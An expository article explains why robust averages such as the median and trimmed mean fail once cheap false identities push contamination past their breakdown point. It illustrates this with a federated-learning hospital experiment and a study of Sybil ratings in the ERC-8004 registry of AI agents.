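# Why robust rating averages fail when rater identities are cheap

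## Averages, medians and false identities

A rating system collects scores from many people about one item, such as a seller or a piece of software, and combines them into one published figure. Most systems publish the mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by their number. Because some scores are mistaken and others dishonest, statisticians have looked since the 1960s for summaries that stay near the truth when part of the data is false. Their field is called robust statistics, and its simplest tool is the median, the middle score when all the scores are put in order. The median can tolerate many false scores, as long as their share of the total stays below a certain limit. On a service where anyone can open more accounts at almost no cost, one dishonest party can add enough false scores to exceed that limit and make the median unreliable.

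### One seller, seven ratings

Suppose a seller has seven honest ratings on a five-star scale: 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The mean is 30/7, or 4.29, and the median is the fourth rating in order, which is 4. If a competitor adds a one-star rating, the mean drops to 31/8, or 3.88. The median is now halfway between the two middle ratings, which are both 4, so it stays at 4.

The mean moves because it uses the full value of every rating. If a share ε of all the ratings is false and every false rating has the value v, an honest mean μ becomes (1 − ε)μ + εv. The shift is therefore ε times the distance from v to μ, here one eighth of 3.29 stars. A rating affects the median only through its place in the order, so a rating far below the rest lowers the median no more than one slightly below the rest. The median still moves a little, which is easier to see on a finer scale. Five scores of 78, 82, 85,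 88 and 91 out of 100 have a median of 85 and a mean of 84.8. Adding a zero lowers the median to 83.5 and the mean to 70.7.

The competitor can of course keep going. Further one-star ratings do this to the seller's figures:

| False ratings added | Share of all ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.29 | 4 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 3.88 | 4 |
| 2 | 22% | 3.56 | 4 |
| 4 | 36% | 3.09 | 4 |
| 5 | 42% | 2.92 | 3.5 |
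| 6 | 46% | 2.77 | 3 |

After six false ratings the median has sunk to 3, the lowest score that any honest customer gave. The mean is already below that.

### Two ways to model false ratings

An item has n honest ratings and m false ones. The contamination fraction, ε = m/(n + m), is the share of ratings that are false, and the honest fraction is 1 − ε.

Statisticians model contamination in two standard ways. In the older model, from a 1964 paper by Peter Huber, each rating is drawn independently. With probability 1 − ε it comes from D, the distribution of honest ratings, and with probability ε it comes from E, which can be any distribution. The ratings therefore follow the mixture (1 − ε)D + εE. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a 2023 textbook by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, treats ε in this model as a measure of the adversary's power.

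The other model adds a fixed number of arbitrary values to a sample of good observations. David Donoho and Huber used it in 1983, and *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) restates it. In the notation above, m false ratings join n honest ones. The attacker may look at the honest ratings before choosing the false ones, which Huber's model rules out. False ratings make up a share ε of the total when m = εn/(1 − ε), so against 100 honest ratings an attacker needs about 11 false ones to reach ten per cent and 25 to reach twenty.

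With many ratings, the two models give nearly the same answers, and theorists move freely between them. But in Huber's model ε is a constant of the data source, so a larger sample has more of both kinds of rating in the same proportion. In the count model, ε depends on the ratings collected, so it changes whenever somebody adds another one.

In stronger models, the adversary can remove or replace honest observations. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) set most of their results in such a model in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. An outsider on a rating site can usually add ratings but cannot delete other people's, so a model that adds m ratings to the original n fits better here.

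### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator (a rule for computing a figure from data) is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that lets an adversary push the estimate arbitrarily far. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces the idea to work by Joseph Hodges in 1967. Frank Hampel generalised it soon afterwards, and Donoho and Huber gave it the finite-sample form that suits a list of ratings. Huber compared the breakdown point to the size of the disturbance that makes a bridge collapse.

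Suppose buyers report how many days a delivery took, and the form accepts any number. One false report can then move the mean as far as its sender likes, because the sender can enter a million days or more. With n honest reports, the mean's breakdown point is thus 1/(n + 1), which goes to 0 as n grows, and textbooks simply give it as 0.

The median has a breakdown point of one half. Suppose an attacker adds m false values to n honest ones and places them all below the lowest honest value. As long as m is smaller than n, the middle of the combined list falls above the last false value, so the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The same holds if the attacker puts the false values at the top or scatters them. When m equals n, one of the two middle values is false, and the attacker can move the midpoint as far as desired. No estimator that shifts with the data when every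 value shifts by the same amount has a higher breakdown point.

Star ratings complicate the definition of a breakdown point because no score can fall below one star. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) describes the usual adjustment, which counts an estimate as broken once it reaches the end of the permitted range, and notes that statisticians have argued over whether reaching the end should count. Under that definition, the mean of a five-star scale does not have a breakdown point of 0, because one honest rating above one star keeps it off the minimum. However, false ratings move the mean in proportion to their share, starting from the first. The median can withstand a large share of false ratings before it changes abruptly.

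The trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, discards a fixed share of the ratings at each end and averages the rest. Its breakdown point equals that share (Po-Ling Loh, *Short course on robust statistics*, lecture notes, 2025), which someone has to choose in advance. If the seller's site drops one rating at each end, one false rating lowers the trimmed mean only from 4.4 to 4.17. With two false ratings, one remains after trimming and the trimmed mean falls to 3.71.

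The trimmed mean is still useful because, unlike the median, it can estimate the mean of honest ratings without assuming that they are spread evenly around their centre. Even before any attack, the seller's honest ratings have a median of 4 but a mean of 4.29. Trimming does require a value for ε, but a site that knows the usual spread of honest ratings can instead trim until the remaining ratings are no more spread out than that. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* includes an exercise to prove that if both the spread and ε are unknown, no method can match the accuracy of a well-chosen trim, however many ratings come in.

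### What a robust guarantee promises

Every guarantee in robust statistics is a conditional. IF the contamination fraction is below a threshold, THEN the error is below a stated bound.

The bound for the median is easy to derive. Let honest scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around the true value, and measure distances in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Write Φ(b) for the share of honest scores that lie below a point b. The most damaging thing an attacker can do is to put every false score far out on one side, say the high side. The median of the whole is then the point b with half of all scores below it. Only honest scores lie down there, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives

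b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

Loh's notes show that no estimator that shifts with the data has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. If scores run to 100 and honest scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, five per cent contamination moves the median by at most 0.7 points, twenty per cent by 3.2, and forty per cent by 9.7. At fifty per cent, the equation for this limit has no solution.

That calculation supposes an endless supply of scores. A finite list adds ordinary sampling error, and a University of Washington lecture, *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), gives the complete statement for that case. Let honest scores be normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let fewer than a share ε of the n + m scores be false, with ε below one half. Then for any t above Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), the probability that the median lies more than tσ from μ is at most

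2 exp(−2(n + m)(Φ(t) − 1/2 − ε)²).

As scores accumulate, this probability shrinks very fast, and the median almost surely lies within about 2.5εσ of the truth when ε is small. (The 2.5 is √(2π), a safe upper bound that is roughly double the worst case in Loh's formula.) More scores at the same ε do not reduce the error beyond that order, because an attacker can choose false scores that make the overall data look identical under two candidate truths if they are close enough together. No calculation can then tell them apart.

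### The fraction is an assumption

Such a theorem assumes a limit on false ratings. Computing a median or a trimmed mean neither counts the false ratings nor keeps them out, so the formula still returns a number when the assumption is wrong.

Many robust methods take an upper limit on the corrupt share, ε, as an input, and their output can be arbitrarily wrong if the true share is higher. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) show how to do without this input. They run the method once for each of a series of guesses at the corrupt share, from the largest the method can tolerate down to very small ones. Each run gives an answer and a margin of error. They then pick the smallest guess whose answer agrees, within the margins, with the answers from all the larger guesses. The result is at most about three times as far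 from the truth as it would be if the share were known. However, the proof still assumes that the true share is below the method's breakdown point.

Judging how far off an estimate might be is harder still. A site can compute a median without knowing ε, but it cannot put an error bar on the result, because the bar's width depends on ε. Nor can it estimate ε from the ratings, since false ratings may follow any distribution, including one that closely resembles honest opinion. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) shows how much wider the error bar must be for normal data when ε is unknown. With N scores in total and ε known, the best error bar has a width of order 1/√N + ε. With ε unknown, the width is of order 1/√(log N) + 1/√(log(1/ε)), and it stays that wide even when every score is honest. Constants aside, a width of 0.1 takes about a hundred clean scores when ε is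 known and a 44-digit number of them when it is not. The result for unknown ε still assumes the statistician knows that contamination is at most five per cent.

In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) extended the result to data with many dimensions, such as customers' separate scores for a seller's speed, accuracy and courtesy. They found the same logarithmic penalty, with the same five per cent ceiling, and a computational penalty as well. For a broad class of algorithms, the computation needed rises very steeply as the error region shrinks.

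For measurement errors, five per cent may be a fair guess at the maximum share of bad readings, because instruments fail at some typical rate and one broken sensor does not cause others to fail. The same reasoning does not apply to ratings, because one person can open many accounts and submit a false rating from each.

### Sybil attacks and the cost of an identity

A rater is an account that submits ratings, an identity is the account's name or key, and a principal is the person or organisation that controls the account. A robust average counts raters, but its users care about the opinions of many separate principals.

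*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines peer-to-peer systems, which are networks of computers without a central operator. These systems protect themselves by copying a file or task to several remote machines, so that one hostile machine can do little harm. But a machine on the network can distinguish the others only by their identities. If one hostile party presents many identities, the system may send it all the copies and gain no protection. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack. A Sybil identity is therefore one of several identities that a single party controls and presents as independent. Douceur also argued that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

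The share of false ratings can be much larger than the share of dishonest principals. Among the seller's seven customers and one competitor, only the competitor is dishonest, or one principal in eight. If the competitor opens six accounts, six of the 13 ratings, or 46 per cent, are false.

The number of accounts the competitor opens depends on what each one costs. Douceur's paper opens with a line from Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Each persona therefore has a cost, though a low one. The identity cost, c, is the money, effort or computing time the attacker spends to add one more false identity and its rating. An attack with m false ratings then costs about c × m, and the contamination fraction in every theorem above, m/(n + m), rises with each false rating the attacker adds.

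## How added identities carry a robust estimate past its guarantee

As an attacker adds false ratings to an item, the median moves away from honest customers' opinion, slowly at first and then faster. Once there are as many false ratings as honest ones, the attacker can choose the score.

### How far the median moves

Suppose an item has n honest ratings and an attacker adds m false ones, all higher than the honest ones. The median is the middle of the combined list, so half of the n + m ratings lie below it. All of those are honest, because the false ratings sit at the top. The share of honest ratings below the median is therefore

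(n + m)/(2n) = 1/2 + m/(2n).

Without an attack this share is one half, and each false rating raises it by 1/(2n). The share also equals 1/(2(1 − ε)), where 1 − ε = n/(n + m) is the honest fraction. This is the number inside the median's error formula for normally distributed scores. The share does not depend on the scores being normal, and *A Measure of Directional Outlyingness with Applications to Image Data and Video* (2016) gives the same formula for a general distribution of honest scores.

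For example, suppose 100 honest ratings on a five-star scale follow a normal distribution with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the attacker adds five-star ratings.

| False ratings (m) | Contamination fraction | Honest ratings below the median | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 20 | 17% | 60% | 3.63 | 3.75 |
| 50 | 33% | 75% | 3.84 | 4.00 |
| 90 | 47% | 95% | 4.32 | 4.21 |
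| 99 | 49.7% | 99.5% | 4.79 | 4.25 |
| 101 | 50.2% | 100% | 5.00 | 4.25 |

With exactly 100 false ratings, the attacker can set the median to any value between the lowest and highest honest ratings by giving all the false ratings that value. With 101, the attacker can set it to any value on the scale.

The first 20 false ratings raise the median by about 0.006 stars each. The nine that take the count from 90 to 99 raise it by about 0.05 each, roughly eight times as much. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, explain why the error curve must bend. Near ε = 0, the worst-case error of estimators like the median is roughly proportional to ε. It cannot stay proportional, because it must grow without limit as ε nears the breakdown point. In the example, a straight line in ε with the starting slope would give an error of 0.30 stars at 90 false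 ratings, but the actual error is 0.82.

The median loses its advantage over the mean even before it breaks down. From the 83rd false rating on, the mean is closer to the honest average of 3.5, because a false rating on a five-star scale can be at most 1.5 stars above that average. After 101 false ratings, the median is wrong by the full 1.5 stars and the mean by half that.

Only the order of the ratings counts, so 90 false ratings scattered between 4.4 and 5 raise the median to 4.32, just as five-star ratings would. A filter that deletes extreme ratings would have trouble telling them from honest ones, because some honest customers also rate the seller above 4.4.

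The median's protection also depends on how much honest customers agree. Suppose 55 buyers give a product five stars and 45 give it one star. The median is 5. Ten false one-star ratings lower it to 3, and an eleventh lowers it to 1, with false ratings making up only 10 per cent of the total. The eleven ratings lower the mean from 3.20 to 2.98. The median is still within the range of honest opinion, as guaranteed, but here that range covers the whole scale.

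An attacker who could also get honest ratings deleted would do more damage at the same contamination fraction ε. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) compare the two situations in *When does the Tukey Median work?* If the attacker can only add ratings, a share (1/2 − ε)/(1 − ε) of honest scores stays above the median, which in counts is (n − m)/(2n). If the attacker can also replace ratings, the share falls to 1/2 − ε. When ε is one third, those shares are 25 and 17 per cent, and the median in the example would reach 3.98 with replacement instead of 3.84. Either attacker needs half of the final list to break the median completely.

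### Why no other estimator can do better

Neither the median nor any other method can find the truth when half of the ratings are false.

Suppose a poor product has 100 honest ratings scattered around 2 stars. An attacker who knows how honest ratings usually spread adds 100 false ones scattered in the same way around 4. Now suppose a good product has 100 honest ratings around 4, and its attacker adds 100 false ones around 2. The two lists have the same distribution, so a method that uses only the ratings must treat them the same way. An estimate of 3 is off by one star for both products, and any other estimate is off by more than one star for at least one of them.

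In general, the attacker builds a mirror image of honest opinion around a different value. Any single answer is then wrong by at least half the distance between the two values in one of the two cases. Choosing the answer at random does not help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least the whole distance. The argument applies to outlier filters, clustering and trained classifiers as well as averages. On a scale without limits, the attacker can put the mirror image at any distance. An attacker with more than n false accounts can use n of them and leave the others idle.

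With fewer than n false ratings, the attacker can still build part of the mirror image. Suppose a seller has 100 honest ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true average is either 3.5 or 4.17. The sets of honest ratings expected in these two cases overlap by half. If the true average is 3.5, the attacker needs only 50 false ratings to supply the half of the 4.17 set that lies outside the overlap. If it is 4.17, the attacker needs only 50 to supply the missing half of the 3.5 set. Either way, the list has 50 ratings from the overlap, 50 typical only of the lower average and 50 typical only of the higher one. Its median is 3.84, midway between the two averages.

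*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) uses a condition from earlier work, under which an attacker can make two truths produce identical data when the share of honest ratings outside their overlap is at most ε/(1 − ε), or m/n in counts. When m reaches n, every pair of truths meets this condition, however far apart they are.

For normally distributed honest scores, the condition gives the smallest possible worst-case error exactly. With m false ratings, an attacker can make two true values indistinguishable if they are at most 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + m/(2n)) apart, where σ is the standard deviation of honest scores. Half of that maximum distance is the median's worst-case error, so no method has a smaller worst case than the median, even if its estimate does not shift along with the data.

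How fast does the error grow as m approaches n? Earlier work had settled the rate only for contamination below one fifth. Kotekal and Gao prove that from there up to one half the median's error is, up to a constant factor, at most

σ√(log(e(n + m)/(n − m))),

and that no method can improve on this rate. The important quantity is n − m, the lead that honest ratings still have. If the lead is a tenth of n, the median can be off by 1.64 standard deviations. If it is a hundredth of n, the figure is 2.58, and for a thousandth it is 3.29. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so for normal scores most of the damage comes in the last step, when the lead disappears. The slow growth comes from the normal curve, which has few honest scores far from its centre. In the example of the divided buyers, the median crossed the whole scale while the honest lead was still large.

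A site could escape the limit only by knowing something about the false ratings. Kotekal and Gao study a case where it has such knowledge. In their main model, every false score has the same random noise as an honest one and differs only by a shift. A method based on Fourier analysis can then estimate the truth with an error that shrinks to zero as ratings accumulate, provided that honest ratings' lead over false ones grows faster than the square root of the total. When half the ratings are false, even this method fails, because a mirror image of the honest ratings is also a set of shifted scores with ordinary noise.

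They also describe a result showing that if false scores are all shifted upwards, the truth can be recovered even when most scores are false, because only honest scores come from the unshifted distribution. That would help a site where attackers only praise. But competitors also leave bad ratings, and an attacker who controls the accounts can choose the noise as well as the shift. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), by Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant, replaces the single estimate with a short list that contains at least one accurate estimate.

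### The price of a false majority

To reach a contamination fraction of ε, an attacker must add nε/(1 − ε) false ratings to n honest ones. A fraction of one third takes n/2 false ratings, and one half, where the median breaks, takes n. If each identity costs c, breaking the median therefore costs about c × n. At a hypothetical ten cents per identity, an attacker could break a seller's median score from 100 honest ratings for about ten dollars.

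A guarantee that holds while an attacker controls less than half of the ratings is therefore a guarantee against attackers with a budget below c × n. This threshold is proportional to both the number of honest ratings and the cost of an identity, but it does not depend on how much the score is worth to the attacker. A good score may be worth far more than c × n to a seller, and then the median gives no reason to expect the seller to stay below half.

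Other robust estimators take fewer false ratings to break. A trimmed mean that discards 20 per cent of the ratings at each end removes all m false ones only while m is at most 0.2(n + m), which means at most n/4. With 100 honest ratings, the 26th false rating survives the trimming. Beyond that point, trimming can make the estimate worse. With 50 false five-star ratings in the earlier example, the site discards 30 ratings at each end, which removes only 30 of the false ratings along with the 30 lowest honest ones. The trimmed mean is then 4.03, slightly worse than the plain mean of 4.00.

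| Estimator | Contamination fraction at which it fails | False ratings needed against 100 honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% trimmed mean | 10% | 12 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 20% | 26 |
| Tukey median, two or more scores per rating | 33% | 50 |
| Median | 50% | 100 |

The Tukey median extends the median to ratings that consist of several scores, such as one for speed and one for courtesy. With two scores, each rating is a point on a map, and any straight line through a candidate centre divides the ratings into two sides. A centre's depth is the smallest number of ratings that any such line leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the centre with the greatest depth. Zhu and colleagues report that its breakdown point is one third when honest scores are symmetric around their centre. Without symmetry it is only 1/(d + 1) for d scores per rating, so an attacker needs n/d false identities. With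 five scores per rating, 20 false accounts could be enough to overturn the ratings of 100 honest customers. The same paper gives an algorithm that restores the breakdown point to one half under symmetry, and a site can also take the ordinary median of each score separately. Neither option raises the price of an attack above c × n.

Most attackers do not need a complete breakdown. Suppose the site rounds scores to the nearest half star, so the seller gets four stars once the median passes 3.75. Of the 100 honest ratings in the example, about 69 lie below 3.75 and 31 above it. The attacker needs 38 false ratings to make up the difference and one more to move the median past 3.75, which costs 39c, compared with 100c for full control. In general, the number of false ratings needed to move the median past a target is about the number of honest ratings below the target minus the number above it.

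Ke and Avella Medina (2026) generalize this question in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*. Their threshold breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount, and they derive it for a family of estimators between the mean and the median. They count changed observations, not added ones. Changing a low rating to a high one removes a rating from one side and adds one to the other, so an attacker who could do this would need only about 20 changes to reach 3.75. The higher count, for added ratings, applies only if attackers cannot alter or remove other people's ratings.

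An operator can choose the level of corruption an estimator expects, but this setting mattered little in the experiments of *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025). The study held the true corruption at 20 per cent and varied the expected level from 1 to 46 per cent. Most estimators gave nearly the same error throughout, though one, PGD, did worse when the expected level was too low. This is reassuring for data with a stable minority of bad points, but an attacker who can open more accounts changes the true corruption, which the experiment kept fixed.

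The same limit applies to methods that do not need the contamination fraction as an input, such as the procedure of Jain and colleagues. They point out that every algorithm has a breakdown point below one half, because none can estimate accurately when more than half the data is corrupt. They also prove that no rule for choosing among the answers from different guesses of the fraction can guarantee an error less than twice the one that a known fraction would give. Their procedure also cannot detect that ε has passed one half. If 60 of 100 ratings are false and imitate honest opinion around another value, the data look exactly like ratings with 40 false entries and that other value as the truth. The procedure then returns the attacker's value, with the margin of error for a 40 per cent attack.

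### Each item has its own fraction

In all of these formulas, n is the number of honest ratings on one item, not the size of the site's membership. Suppose an item has three honest ratings of 4, 4 and 5 stars. Two false one-star ratings leave the median at 4, a third lowers it to 2.5, and a fourth lowers it to 1. The attacker needs the same four accounts however many honest members the site has.

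The site-wide share of false identities can therefore be very misleading. If a site has 20,000 honest raters and one attacker with 50 accounts, only about 0.25% of its accounts are false. But if each of those 50 accounts rates every item, the attacker supplies at least half of the ratings on every item with 50 or fewer honest ones. The attacker can also reuse the accounts, paying to create each one only once and then only to submit each rating, so attacking many items costs less than c × n per item.

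False ratings can outnumber honest ones on items with few ratings even when nobody targets those items. If 10 per cent of all ratings on a site are false and fall on items at random, an item with three ratings has a false majority with a probability of 2.8 per cent, or about 280 in every 10,000 such items. With five ratings per item the probability drops to 0.9 per cent, and with twenty or more it is negligible. Huber's model, which treats ε as a constant of the data source, describes this situation well, but it does not describe an attacker who picks the item with the fewest honest ratings.

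A new item is the extreme case. Before its first honest rating, n is zero, so a single false rating is all the evidence. To stay in control afterwards, the attacker has to add one false rating, at cost c, for each honest one that arrives.

### Robust rules in an experiment with Sybil hospitals

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested several averaging rules while increasing the number of Sybil identities. They studied federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. In each round, every hospital trains the current model on its own data and sends the new parameters to a server, which combines them into the next model. This is the same problem as combining ratings, because each participant submits a number for each parameter and the server has to produce one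 value from them.

They divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a small model, with 4,225 parameters, to predict which patients would die in hospital. Groups of 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybil identities joined from the tenth of 50 rounds, making up 17, 33, 50 or 60 per cent of the participants. All the Sybils sent the same random numbers and declared a dataset of average size, so each had the weight of an average hospital. They measured the model's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and without an attack the plain weighted mean reached about 0.87.

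The mean fell to 0.83 with two Sybils and to 0.57 with five, which held a third of the weight. The median, a trimmed mean and a rule called Krum, which picks the one submission closest to its nearest neighbours, all held up against five Sybils. The median reached 0.89, slightly better than the mean without any attack. All three failed when Sybils held 50 or 60 per cent of the weight. The median produced a model that gave every patient the same risk, and Krum picked a Sybil's submission, because ten identical submissions are closer to one another than those of ten real hospitals. The researchers had given the robust rules an advantage by supplying the true number of Sybils to each rule that could use it.

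A more realistic attack came close to the mirror image described above. Each Sybil trained on 5,000 real records with the outcomes inverted, so it learned to classify dying patients as safe.

| Rule | AUC with 5 Sybils (33%) | AUC with 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means that the model has learned the task but ranks the patients in reverse. Reversing Krum's ranking would change its AUC from 0.113 to 0.887, which is as good as its honest result at 33 per cent. The server received two equally coherent sets of submissions, and Krum selected the wrong one.

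An attacker can win once it controls half of the identities, but a careless attack can still fail. When each of ten Sybils added a lot of its own random noise, the median dropped only to 0.79 and Krum stayed at 0.90, because the false submissions no longer agreed with each other. With less noise, the median failed again, but Krum still resisted the attack.

A careful attacker, however, may do serious damage with fewer identities. Tertulino and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimised submissions defeated robust rules even when attackers made up less than half of the participants, and say that their own simpler attacks understate the weakness. The number of parameters is one reason to expect this. Diakonikolas and Kane show that taking the median of each coordinate separately keeps the error in every coordinate small, but that the combined error can grow with the square root of the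 number of coordinates, which is 65 for 4,225 parameters.

The experiment also tested FoolsGold, a rule that does not need an honest majority. It compares participants' submissions over time and reduces the weight of those that resemble each other too closely, on the assumption that Sybils with one owner act alike. FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.89 even when identical Sybils were 60 per cent of the participants, and it also withstood the inverted records. But when five Sybils, a third of the participants, added independent noise to their submissions, the real hospitals resembled each other more than the Sybils did, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight. By the 26th round the Sybils had all of the weight, and the AUC ended at 0.46.

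## Sybil ratings measured in an open registry of AI agents

The researchers chose the number of Sybils in the hospital experiment, but in a public rating system the attackers choose it, and outsiders can only estimate it afterwards. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries that give identities to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks and make payments for someone) and collect ratings of them. Its registries suit such an estimate unusually well because every rating stays on public record. They run on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together and that anyone can write to for a small fee, called gas. They went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

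For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on these three chains up to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings, and classed most of the raters as Sybils.

### What the registries store and who may rate

The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet in service on any of the three chains when the study ended.

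A rating consists of a number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, two optional tags that name what the number measures, such as "uptime", and an optional link to further evidence. The registry has no official score. Anyone who wants one calls a function that averages the ratings from a list of raters, which they must supply. The designers required the list because they knew that an average over all raters is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. They expected other services to work out which raters deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services had emerged.

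To rate an agent, a person needs only a wallet, which is an account controlled by a cryptographic key, and enough money for the transaction fee. They do not have to register or to have used the agent. The registry rejects ratings only from the agent's owner and the operators the owner has authorised. An owner can evade this rule by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating from there, because the check compares addresses and nothing connects the new address to the owner.

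Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* were stricter than the version that launched. The first (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required raters to register and the rated agent to authorise each client's feedback. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) let unregistered clients rate but kept the authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The launched version has neither the authorisation nor the limit. Authorisation would have kept strangers from posting bad ratings, but a dishonest agent could have authorised its own Sybils and refused its unhappy clients. The later draft included a warning that Sybil attacks would remain possible.

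### How many ratings it takes to move a score

If rating values have no limit, an attacker can set an agent's mean rating to any value τ by adding one rating. For an agent with n honest ratings and mean μ, that rating is (n + 1)τ − nμ. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its score to 0.

A site that reads the registry can protect itself from this attack by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker then has to add several ratings of 100. With m of them, the mean becomes (nμ + 100m)/(n + m), which reaches τ when

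m = n(τ − μ)/(100 − τ),

rounded up to a whole number. If twelve ratings average 85, lifting the mean to 90 takes 12 × 5/10 = 6 top ratings. The false share is then one third, and in general it is (τ − μ)/(100 − μ), whatever the value of n. An agent with ten times as many honest ratings needs ten times as many false ones.

Pushing a score close to 100 takes many more ratings. The same agent would need 24 top ratings to reach 95 and 168 to reach 99. Lowering a good score takes few ratings, because a good score is much further from zero than from 100. An agent with 18 ratings averaging 95 falls to 90 after a single zero.

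Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to ratings whose tags appear to use a 0–100 scale. On each chain, the median agent needed only one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer. To reach 95, more than 60 per cent needed five or fewer. So few were enough because most agents have few ratings. Rated agents averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain.

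### The price of a false rating

The median gas fee for one rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The median agent was one rating away from a score of 90, so these are also the median costs of raising a score to 90.

These gas fees are close to the identity cost c, but a new wallet must also be funded, and that transfer has its own gas fee. An attacker can move a plain average by reusing one wallet, since the registry does not limit how often a wallet rates an agent. One wallet on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. A site that counts only one rating per wallet forces the attacker to pay for a new wallet each time, which adds little where gas is this cheap. Excluding the transfers that fund new wallets, overturning the median of 100 honest ratings would cost about $5.50 on Ethereum, 42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 27 cents on Base.

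To estimate how much a score is worth to an attacker, Xiong and colleagues used the payments that agents on Base received through x402, a system that lets programs pay for web services automatically. They discarded every payment into a wallet that several agents shared, so the payment totals are probably too low. Among agents with remaining payments, the median had received 70 cents and the mean was $16.74. Seventy cents would pay for 259 false ratings on Base. The researchers did not test whether clients choose agents by their scores, or whether anyone lost money because of a false score.

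### Finding raters with a common funder

A new wallet is empty, so somebody has to send it money before it can pay for gas. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater's wallet to the address that first funded it, then to that address's first funder, and so on back to the original source. They flagged raters whose wallets shared a source. They also linked wallets across the three blockchains when the same address had funded them, and ignored first payments from smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain.

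| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

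Separate principals can share a funder. Some platforms register agents for their customers, and one account linked to a platform called Nookplot passed on 6,909 identities, each to a different address. If such a platform also sends new customers their first gas money, those customers all have the same funder. Customers of an exchange also share a funder if it pays withdrawals from a single ordinary account. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but not ordinary accounts, and they gave no error rate for the method. In *AgentValve*, a proposal for limiting payments to untrusted agents, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) describe the flagged raters more cautiously, as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns".

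Some of the flagged wallets behaved in ways that are harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 within 24 hours. Nearly three quarters of these ratings were exactly 70. The group produced about 74 per cent of all ratings on that chain, so even if every other flag were a mistake, most ratings there would still come from wallets with the same funder. The published cases include no such dominant group on Base, so its figure of 90.6 per cent depends more on the funding rule.

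Other evidence also suggests automatic rating on Base. About 41 per cent of rated agents there had no link to a description file, so a client could not have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them. Flagged raters had rated 98.5 per cent of these agents.

The rule can also miss Sybils. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a rating of 100. Of these wallets, 79 were never active again. The rule did not count the contract as a funder, and the researchers found the operator only by tracing the funding transactions by hand or with additional data. An attacker could evade even this tracing by funding each wallet from a different source.

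A common funder is evidence that ratings are not independent, but the ratings may still be accurate. For example, a monitoring service might use several wallets to record accurately whether agents respond. A reader who took its reports for the views of separate clients would overestimate how many principals had an opinion.

### What happened when the flagged ratings were gone

Xiong and colleagues then recalculated every agent's score without the flagged ratings. The most common result on BNB Smart Chain and Base was no score, because 3,356 agents on BNB Smart Chain and 24,822 on Base had no other ratings. On Ethereum, 247 agents lost all their ratings.

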